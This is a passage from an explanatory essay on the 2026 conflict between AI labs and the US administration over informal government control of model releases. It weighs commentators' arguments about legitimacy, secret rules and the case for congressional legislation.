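Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, bases his argument on power instead. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he takes up Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, Thompson argues, no state will let a private company decide how to use it. He says the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

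Wiblin replied that this argument moves from predicting what powerful governments do to accepting it. He added that a government with Thompson's fear would have acted against every lab, not just the one that had refused a contract term. That point was strong in March but became weaker in June, when officials also restrained OpenAI, even though it had given the Pentagon what it wanted.

### The case against pressure without rules

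The critics' argument doesn't depend on which side was right about Claude or Fable:

1. Power over companies is legitimate only if the public can read the rules and a company can challenge how officials apply them.
2. Officials have influenced releases through private requests and an unpublished framework, without a law that clearly allows it.

Such power is then illegitimate even when officials use it well. Conner gives the example of a White House that secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out. Ball's complaint is more basic. He thinks that in June even the administration did not know what a lab had to do to get a powerful model approved.

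The best reply is that officials sometimes have to act before Congress can, and that publishing every test would help attackers. The critics mostly accept this. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz supported formal review of the most powerful models if the procedures were hard to abuse, but feared the White House would improvise instead.

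Both camps have reason to want legislation. Luckey wants elected leaders to decide, which would include Congress, and Thompson calls for new laws on surveillance. The blogger John Gruber (2026), who sympathised with Thompson's case against corporate rule, remarked that Congress was absent from the whole affair.

Ball explains the absence by saying that hardly anyone who wants quick results still expects to get them through Congress. Anthropic and the administration could each fairly accuse the other of making policy without a vote. Anthropic used a contract to limit surveillance that legislators had not limited, and the administration used export law to license models, although legislators had never created a licence for them.

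Some people in the industry would now prefer rules like Biden's to the shifting demands of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A licensing law could well give the state more control than it has today, because officials could block a model openly and for longer than 18 days. But labs would know the conditions in advance, and voters would know who was responsible for the decision.
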